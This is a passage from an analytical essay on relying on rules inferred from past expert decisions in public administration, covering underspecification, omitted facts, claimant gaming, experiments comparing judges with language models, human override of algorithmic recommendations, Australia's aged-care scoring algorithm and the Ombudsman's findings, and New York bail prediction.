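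The computer scientist Bryan Ford thinks that automation makes this worse. In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), he argues that a learned rule wrongly treats the past as the right guide to the future. When people make the decisions, one of them may eventually notice a repeated mistake and point it out, but he fears that nobody may notice it once it is part of an automated rule. He doesn't think a readable rule would solve the problem, because fitting selects the one that most closely reproduces past errors from all the readable rules a ministry could adopt.

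Ford is right about what fitting selects, but a ministry can change the result before adopting it. A readable rule can expose a mistake that experts share, as with the psychiatrists who overrated suspiciousness. The ministry can also alter one fact in a file and see whether the rule's decision changes, which is hard to do with an officer who remembers the file. This test is weaker when the prejudice works through a substitute, such as a postcode or a gap in employment. The danger therefore depends on whether anyone looks for shared mistakes, which people have less reason to do when the agreement score is high.

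### Many rules that fit the same record

Dawes found that very different weights can produce nearly the same predictions, so good predictions cannot show which weights are right. Suppose almost every tenant in the ministry's files with three months of arrears has also had a formal warning from the landlord. One rule might rely on the arrears and another on the warning, and both would match the officers' decisions equally well. If a new law then required landlords to send a warning after the first missed payment, the rule based on warnings would start giving grants to people who were barely behind with the rent.

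Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the fitting method support several different rules equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start or order the training. The models in each group did about equally well on ordinary test data but diverged under unfamiliar conditions. One group was trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, accuracy varied much more from model to model than it had on the standard test.

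The choice between equally good rules can matter even when conditions stay the same. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Marx, Calmon and Ustun studied records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one that gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of the people. Those people's predictions depended on which model was chosen, and the small difference in accuracy hardly justified that choice.

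A ministry can use underspecification by fitting several rules to its table of past decisions and comparing them. Where the rules disagree, the past decisions do not determine the answer, and an officer should look at the file. In related work, the 2025 study of the Rashomon effect in sequential decisions found sets of policies that behaved identically but relied on different features. Combinations of these policies coped better with changed conditions than single policies did. But rules fitted to the same table can all miss the same thing, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

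### Facts that the table leaves out

The best-known example of a missing fact comes from Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula might use a professor's habits to predict that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, even though one would outweigh all the factors it includes.

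A woman claiming hardship might have a household income that looks comfortable on paper, but have left her husband last week and have no access to the money. An officer who heard this would grant the claim at once. If one claim in 500 contains a fact like this and the rule misses all of them, expert agreement falls by only 0.2 percentage points. In a year with 100,000 claims, that is 200 families. The studies that compared experts with their models reported averages, and cases this rare barely change an average, however serious they are.

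Meehl did not conclude that people should ignore formulas whenever they felt a case was special. A broken leg is easy to verify and its effect is obvious, whereas most reasons experts give for an exception are much less certain. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust later warned in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to depart from a formula tend to find too many exceptions.

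Another reply is to give the rule more facts. A language model can read letters and interview notes, so it might find the detail about the husband that the table leaves out. This would reduce the problem considerably, but only if someone has asked the claimant the right question and written down her answer.

### When people learn the rule

A rule could match every past decision and still become less accurate once people respond to it. Officers made the decisions in the ministry's files before there was any rule to exploit. Once claimants know that savings above a certain sum lead to refusal, some will move their savings, and the recorded figure will no longer mean what it did in the old files.

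Colombia's poverty score, which determined which households qualified for social programmes, shows how this can happen. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that after local officials received the scoring formula, an unusually large number of households began to score just on the qualifying side of the threshold. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were responsible for some of it.

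Canada's immigration department has chosen secrecy as its defence. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also keeps honest applicants from finding out why they failed or whether the rule is wrong. A better defence is to rely on facts that are hard to fake. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built rules that take account of how easily people can change each kind of behaviour. In a large field experiment in Kenya, these rules did better than standard ones when people had a reason to manipulate their data. The ministry may also welcome some adaptation, such as tenants asking for help early because they have learned that it improves their chances.

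### What the match should be with

These objections are mostly about whether a rule really matches the officers' decisions, which are taken as the standard. A series of experiments on judges raises doubts about that standard.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether an earlier ruling supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent but did not mention the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making*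 (2024) reports that 91 students from elite US law schools, given the same experiment, were swayed by the precedent but not by sympathy for the defendant.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same case. The model is not an inferred rule in the strict sense, since nobody fitted it to these judges' decisions, but the comparison separates what the law requires from what experts do, which agreement scores do not usually distinguish. Like the students, GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy. According to Posner and Saran's summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and even told it to consider sympathy, but it dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant.

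They later ran a second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, with the newer GPT-5 and a case that researchers had earlier given to 61 federal judges. GPT-5 had to decide which state's law should govern a claim after a car accident. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, Wyoming has a firm rule that selects the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota has a looser standard that, on the researchers' reading, points to the state where both parties live. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech press report, says GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time and the judges did so in 52% of cases. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

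This is an extension by the same two researchers, not an independent replication. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% as well, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored only 50%, so not all language models apply the law strictly. The design also cannot fully separate the judges' response to a firm rule from a preference for the particular law that the rule selects.

The first experiment's results for humans have wider support. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a related experiment in which 299 judges from seven countries also showed no effect of precedent.

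If the standard is the law as written, the judges are making the mistake, not the models. A defendant's fate should not depend on whether he seems likeable, and because the judges do not list this factor among their reasons, it is hard to challenge. Posner and Saran favour the view that the models are mistaken. They point out that the model resembled students, whom few people would appoint as judges, and suggest that experienced judges depart from the rules to avoid unjust results. In a 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that language models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, but not what actually moves judges.

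The experiments cannot settle whether the judges' departures were wise, because they contain no independent measure of a just result. The 31 judges were also spread over four versions of the case, fewer than eight to a version on average. The precedent in the war crimes case was deliberately weak, so giving it little weight may have been sound legal judgement. But calling the departures wise would require evidence that they led to better decisions, and a random change in a defendant's likeability is unlikely to be a good reason to decide differently. The argument for the judges is stronger in South Dakota, where the law uses a standard partly to give them some discretion.

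In some areas of law, people's judgement is part of the standard. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, so a system that predicts ordinary people's answers more plausibly measures the right thing in these areas. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, used language models to repeat three studies of ordinary people's judgements, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Like the people in those studies, the models judged negligence more by what others usually do than by costs and benefits, although textbooks put costs and benefits first. So language models do not always follow textbook doctrine, and how they decide may depend on whether they are asked for a judge's ruling or an ordinary person's view. However, the match with people's judgements is incomplete. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes a newer study in which chatbots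 did well in some areas but showed worrying trends. Legal scholars still disagree about whether a reasonable person is an average person or a better one.

Even when everyone agrees that a system should match expert judgment, the experts may disagree widely with one another. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared three families of language models with 123 retired judges who sentenced defendants in two fictional cases. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The researchers used the judges' average sentence as their benchmark, but if some judges are harsh and others lenient, the average may be a sentence that neither group would defend. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own method. They write that expert consensus is not objective truth and that forcing every disagreement into one label can hide real ambiguity.

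### Evidence that would justify reliance

A ministry could still gather enough evidence to rely on a rule for a defined set of claims. It would first specify those claims, for example those from private tenants under the present statute, with complete records and incomes within the range found in the old files. It would also state the rule's aim. Expert agreement is relevant evidence if the aim is to apply the statute as officers now read it, but if the aim is to prevent homelessness, the ministry also needs to test outcomes.

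Within that domain, several officers should decide the same files without seeing each other's answers or the rule's. The ministry can then compare how often the rule agrees with the officers to how often the officers agree with each other, separately for grants and refusals and for groups such as people leaving violent homes. It should base the size of each sample on the number of errors it could accept in a year. If it could accept no more than 100 disagreements in 100,000 claims, a sample of 300 cases is too small, even if it contains no disagreements.

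The disagreements deserve more attention than the agreement score. In the hardship example, the rule and the officers differed on 160 of the 2,000 spare claims. A panel of senior officers could review those 160 without knowing which decision came from the rule, and could interview the claimants to look for facts missing from the file. If the panel mostly sided with the rule, 92% agreement would understate the rule's quality. If it mostly sided with the officers, the ministry would learn which claims to keep out of the rule's domain. The panel should also review a random sample of the claims on which the rule and the officers agreed, to find mistakes they share. It would need some members from outside the office, because a panel made up only of the office's own staff would probably make the same mistakes.

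The ministry could then run the rule alongside its officers on new claims, without letting it decide any, and compare it with other rules that fit the old files equally well. This would show how well the rule works on current claims, but not how claimants behave once it decides them. To test that, the ministry would have to publish the rule, let it decide a small share of claims with a quick way to appeal, and check whether the facts recorded in claims began to change. A good result would justify relying on the rule for those claims until the law, the housing market or claimants' behaviour changed enough to require a new test.

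## The middle view: the rule advises and an official decides

A ministry whose rule has passed these tests may still want an officer to make each decision. On the middle view, the rule recommends a grant or a refusal, and the officer either accepts the recommendation or overrides it with her own decision. Supporters expect this to combine the strengths of the rule and the officer. The rule gives similar files the same starting point, so the outcome depends less on how tired the officer is. The officer can act on facts that the table leaves out, such as a claimant's recent separation from her husband. And because a person made the decision, someone can explain it to the family and answer for it.

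All of this depends on whether the officer can really override the rule. The law must let her depart from it, she needs enough time and information to notice when she should, and her managers must not punish her for doing so. She also has to override it on the right claims.

### How good an override has to be

Suppose the rule makes yes-or-no recommendations on 1,000 claims and gets 80 of them wrong. An officer who spots and overrides half of the wrong recommendations corrects 40 claims. But if she also overrides 40 of the 920 correct ones, or about 4.3%, she adds 40 new mistakes and the total stays at 80. With a better rule that made only 20 mistakes, an officer who spotted half of them would add more mistakes than she corrected if she overrode more than about 1% of the correct recommendations.

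An accurate rule is therefore hard to supervise. With 20 mistakes in 1,000 claims, the officer reads about 50 files for every mistake she could find, and after a long run of sound recommendations she has little reason to stay alert. When she has doubts, she may act on too many of them, as Meehl, Dawes and Faust warned. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a family loses its home after a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful grant only costs money, an officer who mostly overrides refusals could be worth having even if she creates more mistakes than she corrects.

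The middle view depends on officers following good advice and rejecting bad advice. An officer who accepts every recommendation contributes no judgment, while ignoring them all brings back the inconsistency that the rule was meant to remove. Researchers have tested whether people follow advice this selectively, in survey experiments and in real courts and offices.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

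Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for two ways of misusing advice: automation bias, which is relying too heavily on a machine despite contrary evidence, and selective adherence, which is following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about school teachers' employment with the help of predictions of the teachers' performance. The researchers varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

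Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. This is only partly reassuring, because people may rely too heavily on both. The second experiment, with 904 participants, found selective adherence, meaning that people were more likely to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. An official who behaved like this would correct the rule's mistakes for some groups but not for others.

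The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. If so, the result may not last as memories of the scandal fade. But the civil servants may also have differed from the participants in the earlier experiment in other ways, and the design cannot separate these explanations.

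Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, received advice in real cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, studied a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment. This is a set of scores that uses a defendant's age and criminal record to predict whether he will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The judge saw the scores in some cases and not in others, and chance determined which. Across 1,891 cases, providing the scores had little overall effect on the judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, according to the summary by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

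*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial by Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, examined whether the advice had made decisions more accurate. It found that the advice had not improved the judges' decisions on whether to require cash bail, and that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judges made. The results from this county therefore support having an official decide but undermine the case for having a rule advise them.

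Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a highly selective American university, and it is especially relevant because the advice came from inferred rules. They trained two models to predict admission from the university's past decisions, one using a single year of applications and the other using two. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave 73.2% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications in 2022, admissions officers saw a score from one of the two models, chosen at random. If officers followed the scores closely, an applicant's chances would depend on which of two equally defensible models was chosen.

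The officers did not follow the scores closely. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, seeing the higher score rather than the lower one raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect also did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened. The experiment rules out average effects of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would still have raised a typical applicant's chances by about a quarter.

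Lee and colleagues acknowledge that two different habits could explain the result. The officers may have used the score sensibly while discounting small differences, as proponents of the middle view hope. Or they may have paid it little attention, in which case they were independent of the rule but gained little from it. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation, and its officers were used to weighing essays and letters. A benefits officer who sees "refuse" at the top of a file, with forty more waiting, is in a very different position.

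Other studies that Lee and colleagues review suggest that letting officials override an algorithm can help or harm. In a study of Allegheny County's child-welfare formula, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that call screeners who used their own judgement reduced the gap in investigation referral rates between Black and white children to 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that child-welfare screeners were less likely to follow the score their computer displayed when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In Kentucky, by contrast, Albright (2019) found that judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened racial disparities in detention.

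Screeners who hear a caller's story have information that the score lacks, which may be why their overrides helped. A monitor who sees only the machine's data can contribute much less. Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people monitoring automated decisions were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations, the ones where human intervention matters most to the middle view. Advice can also change what an official is trying to achieve. In laboratory experiments by Green and Chen (2021), risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. A judge with full power to release a defendant might still begin to treat bail mainly as a question of risk, because the score measures risk.

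### Can a right of override make things worse?

Green argues that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot provide it, since the evidence shows that they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The promise of oversight still reassures the public and legislators, he argues, so a government can introduce a system that would otherwise be too faulty or controversial to accept. When the system fails, the agency and the company that built it can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

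This objection is stronger than the objection that overseers are imperfect. If the rule is bad and the ministry would have abandoned it without an officer to check it, adding the officer leaves claimants worse off, even if she corrects some of its mistakes. The objection does not apply to a ministry that would have used the rule anyway. Its force also depends on what would replace the rule, since officers who decide unaided make mistakes too.

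People who favour human review can reply that Green's evidence mostly concerns review done under bad conditions. An officer will probably fail to oversee a rule properly when given two minutes for each file, no explanation of the recommendation and a target for clearing claims. A ministry could change those conditions before concluding that people can't oversee a rule.

The first change would be to give officers more time. If they spend two minutes on each of 100,000 claims, they need about 3,300 hours a year. At 30 minutes a claim they need 50,000 hours, roughly the work of 30 full-time officers, so proper review of every claim would use up much of the time the rule was supposed to save. Deferral, in which the rule passes a case to a person when its evidence is too weak, would take less time. If the rule deferred one claim in ten, reviewing each for 30 minutes would take only 5,000 hours.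 But deferral only helps when the rule registers a case as uncertain. The woman who has left her husband looks comfortably off on paper, so the rule would reject her claim with high confidence. The ministry would also have to let claimants ask for a person to review their case, and have officers check a random sample of the claims that were not deferred.

The officer should also see which facts led to the recommendation and where the rule is known to be weak, and she should be able to call the claimant. She could write down her own provisional decision before seeing the recommendation, so that it does not influence her first reading of the case. This takes longer, but it also lets the ministry see how often she changes her mind after seeing it and whether the change is for the better.

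Officers need protection too, because a manager who asks for a written justification of every override, but never of an acceptance, teaches staff to accept. Encouraging overrides for their own sake would be just as bad, because a few unnecessary ones can undo an officer's good work. A better method is to add old files to officers' caseloads, some with recommendations that a panel already knows to be wrong and some with ones it knows to be right. The ministry can then judge officers on both how many mistakes they catch and how many correct recommendations they reject, and find out whether its review system works at all.

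This reply brings the two sides closer. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the system. A ministry that tested its officers with planted files would have some of that evidence. The two sides still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Green would not let the ministry start with the rule and improve the oversight later. He has good reason, given the history of such systems, because an agency that already depends on a rule has little incentive to find out that nobody is really checking it.

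From 2022, Australian law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's welfare payments when the person failed to meet certain obligations. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* describes how the software kept cancelling payments automatically because nobody had added a step for the official's decision. Without that step, the officials' discretion had no practical effect. The error went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, and the employment department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that officials had not considered whether to cancel the payments, although the law left that decision to them.

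### Australia's scoring rule for home care

In a second Australian case, the government deliberately removed the override. Support at Home, a programme that began in November 2025, pays for services such as cleaning, nursing and personal care that help older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a structured digital questionnaire. One algorithm uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The lowest level provides 10,731 Australian dollars a year and the highest 78,106, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level can change a person's funding by about 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year.

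Experts' judgements shaped both the tool's questions and its scoring. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) overview* (2023) says a clinical panel advised on which questions and established tests to include. The Hindustan Times reports that, for the scoring, experts estimated how much support a person would need given particular answers. The article calls this the second-best option. The best would be to assess many people, find out what care they needed, and check whether the care they then received led to good results. The article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Like the hardship ministry's rule before any outcome test, the tool reflects what experts think, and nobody has shown that it gives people the care they need.

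The algorithm applies fixed scoring rules and does not learn from new cases. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that the department described it as simply a "classification algorithm" that applies rules set out in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also calls it "rules-based". If an applicant's answers stay the same, her level changes only when officials change the rules. This makes the case a useful test of the middle view, since the problems that followed cannot be blamed on opaque machine learning.

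### The removal of the override

Before its 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove assessors' power to override the funding level and priority, and the change took effect on 1 November 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Internal papers released under freedom of information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), show that staff could still override the tool to recommend certain short-term care, such as help at the end of life, or a permanent move into residential care. They were not to use the override to change someone's level of continuing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

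According to the same papers, "assessment delegates", officials with legal authority to approve care, formally decided a person's level. But they had to use the prescribed method, which meant accepting the algorithm's result. The assessor still dealt directly with the applicant and contributed clinical judgement to the answers, but neither she nor the delegate could act if they thought the final level was wrong. Whether a law can properly treat a computer's result as an official's decision is a separate question.

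The department's main argument for this was consistency. It wrote in internal talking points that limiting overrides would "ensure consistent and equitable outcomes for clients". By this reasoning, two people with the same answers should get the same funding, even if one has a sympathetic assessor or a persistent relative. The argument is stronger because the budget is fixed, so raising one person's level leaves less for others. An assessor sees the person in front of her and not those still waiting, so she may be too ready to raise a level. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help in June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story.

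But a fixed rule makes only the scoring consistent. Two assessors can still record the same person's memory or mobility differently, and the algorithm will turn their different answers into different levels. The tool contains 11 clinical tests, each with its own margin of error, so the quality of assessors' work matters more once nobody can correct the result. Yet the Ombudsman later found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

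The aged care minister, Sam Rae, defended the tool by citing human involvement as well as consistency. He told parliament that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first" (HelloCare, 2026). This is true, but assessors who supply evidence without deciding the outcome have a weaker role than the middle view gives to an official.

Rae also defended the change by its results. In a radio interview described in HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026), he said that waits for an assessment had fallen from up to ten months to under one month, and that the government could redirect 4 billion dollars left unspent because earlier assessments had been too generous. Neither figure shows that removing the override was a good idea. Ten months was the longest wait, while the ANAO gives an average of 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the change, excluding assessments in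 hospitals. The government was also merging separate assessment services into one, which may itself have shortened waits. People may leave funding unspent because they do not need it or because they cannot find anyone to provide the care. According to HeadTopics, Rae later blamed providers' limited capacity when an MP criticised the government for underspending.

### What the trials had tested

The Department of Health and Aged Care reports that it tried a prototype with 2,000 clients in 2021, and that assessors at 22 organisations used the tool for 22,002 assessments between April and July 2023. The talking points said that the algorithm was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments".

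The phrase is accurate but easy to misread. According to an independent review by the consultancy Taylor Fry, included in the released papers, the department planned to use the trial data to develop a new classification system. The trial tested the questionnaire and collected material for building an algorithm, so it could not have tested the algorithm itself.

Taylor Fry examined whether the data were complete, reliable and representative, mainly for a system that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them. It thought a new classification system should run this way for a period before it affected anyone's funding. It said its review did not cover whether the system would be good enough to remove the human decision-maker. It also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of the assessments used the tests for depression or incontinence, probably because few people met the conditions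 for taking them, and assessors seldom used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial. An algorithm built on these data would have the least information about some of the people whose needs are hardest to see.

Officials told a later Senate hearing that nobody had consulted outside groups on the final algorithm, according to the Busselton-Dunsborough Times' *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. Senator David Pocock objected that the department had not used independent clinicians to verify the results. This would have been the simplest test of expert agreement, and the department could have run it on a few hundred applicants before it removed the override.

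### Complaints and reviews

About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment by the time the Hindustan Times article appeared, and the Older Persons Advocacy Network reported a 50% rise over three months in requests for information and help. The article also raised the suspicion that the algorithm gave people less than experts would have. Lynda Henderson, who had helped design the tool to inform decisions, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. She objected to the government using the tool to make decisions, not to structured assessment itself.

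Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. About 59% of the requests that reached a decision therefore led to a change. That figure isn't the algorithm's error rate across all cases, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good reason for it, and some changes may have corrected a badly recorded answer rather than a fault in the scoring.

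The small number of review requests, 800 against more than 200,000 assessments the department completed in 2024–25, is not evidence of accuracy either. An applicant who does not know how the algorithm reached her level cannot easily tell that it made a mistake, and the review process can be slow and stressful for someone who is frail or confused. Perhaps the best argument for allowing an override at the time of assessment is that it could help people who would never have asked for a review.

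Several groups pressed for it to be restored. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners called for human oversight and accessible review. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter with a similar demand, according to Aged Care Guide. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* describes criticism of the department for blaming assessors when the algorithm gave a wrong result.

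The department then began to let staff amend an assessment after seeing its result. Delegates can see both the original and revised levels, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. The stated purpose was to ensure the assessment included all relevant information, and an honest correction may well produce a more accurate level. But an assessor who believes the level is too low now has an incentive to keep revising the answers until it rises. She would be overriding the algorithm without saying so, and the record would make the applicant look frailer when it should show that the assessor disagreed with the rule.

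Brayne and Christin (2021), whose work Lee and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern in a police department and a criminal court, where predictive tools tended to move discretion to less visible and less accountable places without removing it. An open override would be better for both the department and the applicant. If assessors had to record when they disagreed with the algorithm and why, the department could learn which kinds of people it misjudges. If they adjust the answers instead, the data will make the algorithm look more accurate than it is, and any later version built on those data will be distorted too.

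### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He also found that the trials and consultations the department cited had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, which fits the Taylor Fry review. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that the department did not fully understand the legal framework it had created.

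Anderson called the tool a "technological black box", although it is a fixed rule that appears in legislation. A readable rule is useful only if people can trace how an applicant's answers lead to her funding level, and the public explanations did not make that possible. The department published more information about the algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed it but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.

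His central recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. A result is clinically inappropriate if it misjudges what care somebody needs, which other clinicians can check. A person's best interests are broader, and nearly everyone waiting for home care would be better off with more of it. The second ground could therefore bring back much of the variation that the government wanted to remove, unless the law or guidance defined it more narrowly.

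EconoTimes reports that Anderson did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy or count how many people it had placed at the wrong level. According to Orange City Life, he said that many of the results were inappropriate, but complaints and examples cannot provide an error rate. His findings are strongest on process. A department has acted unreasonably if it has not shown that its rule works, cannot explain its results to the people affected and forbids staff to correct them, even if most of the results turn out to be right.

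### The government's reply and the Senate committee

The department "noted" but did not accept the recommendation on override, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government had announced in July that assessors could refer results they thought wrong to the department, but Anderson doubted that this was enough, according to UA.News. Ministers also expect a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. They have commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of that year.

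An escalation route has some advantages over a general override. A small central team would see difficult cases from the whole country, so it could treat them consistently and notice patterns in the algorithm's mistakes. It would also face less pressure from applicants and their families. But the team would not have met the applicant, the case would take longer, and a busy assessor might refer only the worst results. Anyone who limits the route to "exceptional" cases is also assuming that mistakes are rare, but nobody has measured how often they occur.

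A Senate committee was firmer in its interim report of November 2026. It urged the government to change the law at once so that a person could intervene at the point of assessment, one of 19 recommendations, HeadTopics reports. Senators argued that the algorithms often underestimated people's needs. The committee's chair, Penny Allman-Payne, is a Green, and the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, said the report supported her party's position. Senators from the governing Labor party reserved their view until the final report, which the committee has postponed to November 2027.

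Ruston had already introduced a bill of her own. According to HelloCare (2026), it would let assessors vary the algorithm's result where their clinical judgement showed it was inaccurate, require notices to explain how the tool had been used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment. The explanation matters almost as much as the override, because an applicant who knows how the tool set her level can tell the assessor what was left out.

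Restoring the override would give applicants someone who could listen to them and act on what they said. Whether it would also make funding more accurate depends on how often the algorithm is wrong and how well assessors can tell, and Australia has no good figures for either. Green's warning applies here too, since a government that restored the override could then neglect the scoring rule. The independent review could collect these figures by having pairs of clinicians assess the same applicants without seeing the level the algorithm assigned, then checking some months later whether those applicants had received enough care.

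## What bail and kidney allocation show about copying past decisions

Nobody has compared Australia's scoring rule with the care that older people turned out to need. Economists have made that kind of comparison for bail in New York City, using real judges, a model that copies the judges, and a model that predicts what defendants do next. A more recent study of donated kidneys in the United States examines when a model trained on past decisions should act, hand a case to a person, or depart from past practice.

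After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied cases from 2008 to 2013 in New York City, where judges made about 758,000 such decisions in that period. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this risk from facts available to the judge at the hearing, such as the charge and the criminal record.

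### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail records show whether a released defendant came back to court, but they can't show whether a jailed defendant would have. Researchers call this gap "selective labels" because they see outcomes only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

The gap can badly mislead a model. Suppose judges release young men charged with theft only when a relative comes to the hearing and promises to watch them, but no clerk records that the relative came. Most of the released men return to court. A model trained on their records will rate young men charged with theft as low risk and recommend releasing the jailed ones too, even though no relative came to their hearings. This mistake won't show up in the data, because the jailed men had no chance to miss a court date.

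Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. In New York, the judge who hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges working the same shifts in the same courtroom see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 people. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 14 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 11 miss court. The analysts take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten that the model ranks as riskiest. If five of those ten missed court, that leaves nine who missed court among the other 80. The model would have jailed as many people as the strict judge, with two fewer people missing court. This comparison uses only the actual behavior of people who were released.

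In the real data, the extra people whom stricter judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that if the stricter judges had followed the model's ranking, they could have prevented as many failures while jailing about half as many extra people.

This method can only show what happens when somebody jails more people than a lenient judge does. It provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judges keep in jail. To estimate the effect of replacing every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with the same recorded facts, and then check how much the results depended on this assumption. In their main simulation, a rule could have cut failures by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people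 as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in failures.

The study calls the first figure a reduction in crime, but in New York it refers to missed court dates. The share of all defendants who were released and then failed to appear would have fallen from about 11.3% to 8.5%. Such a gain was possible because the judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

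### The predicted judge

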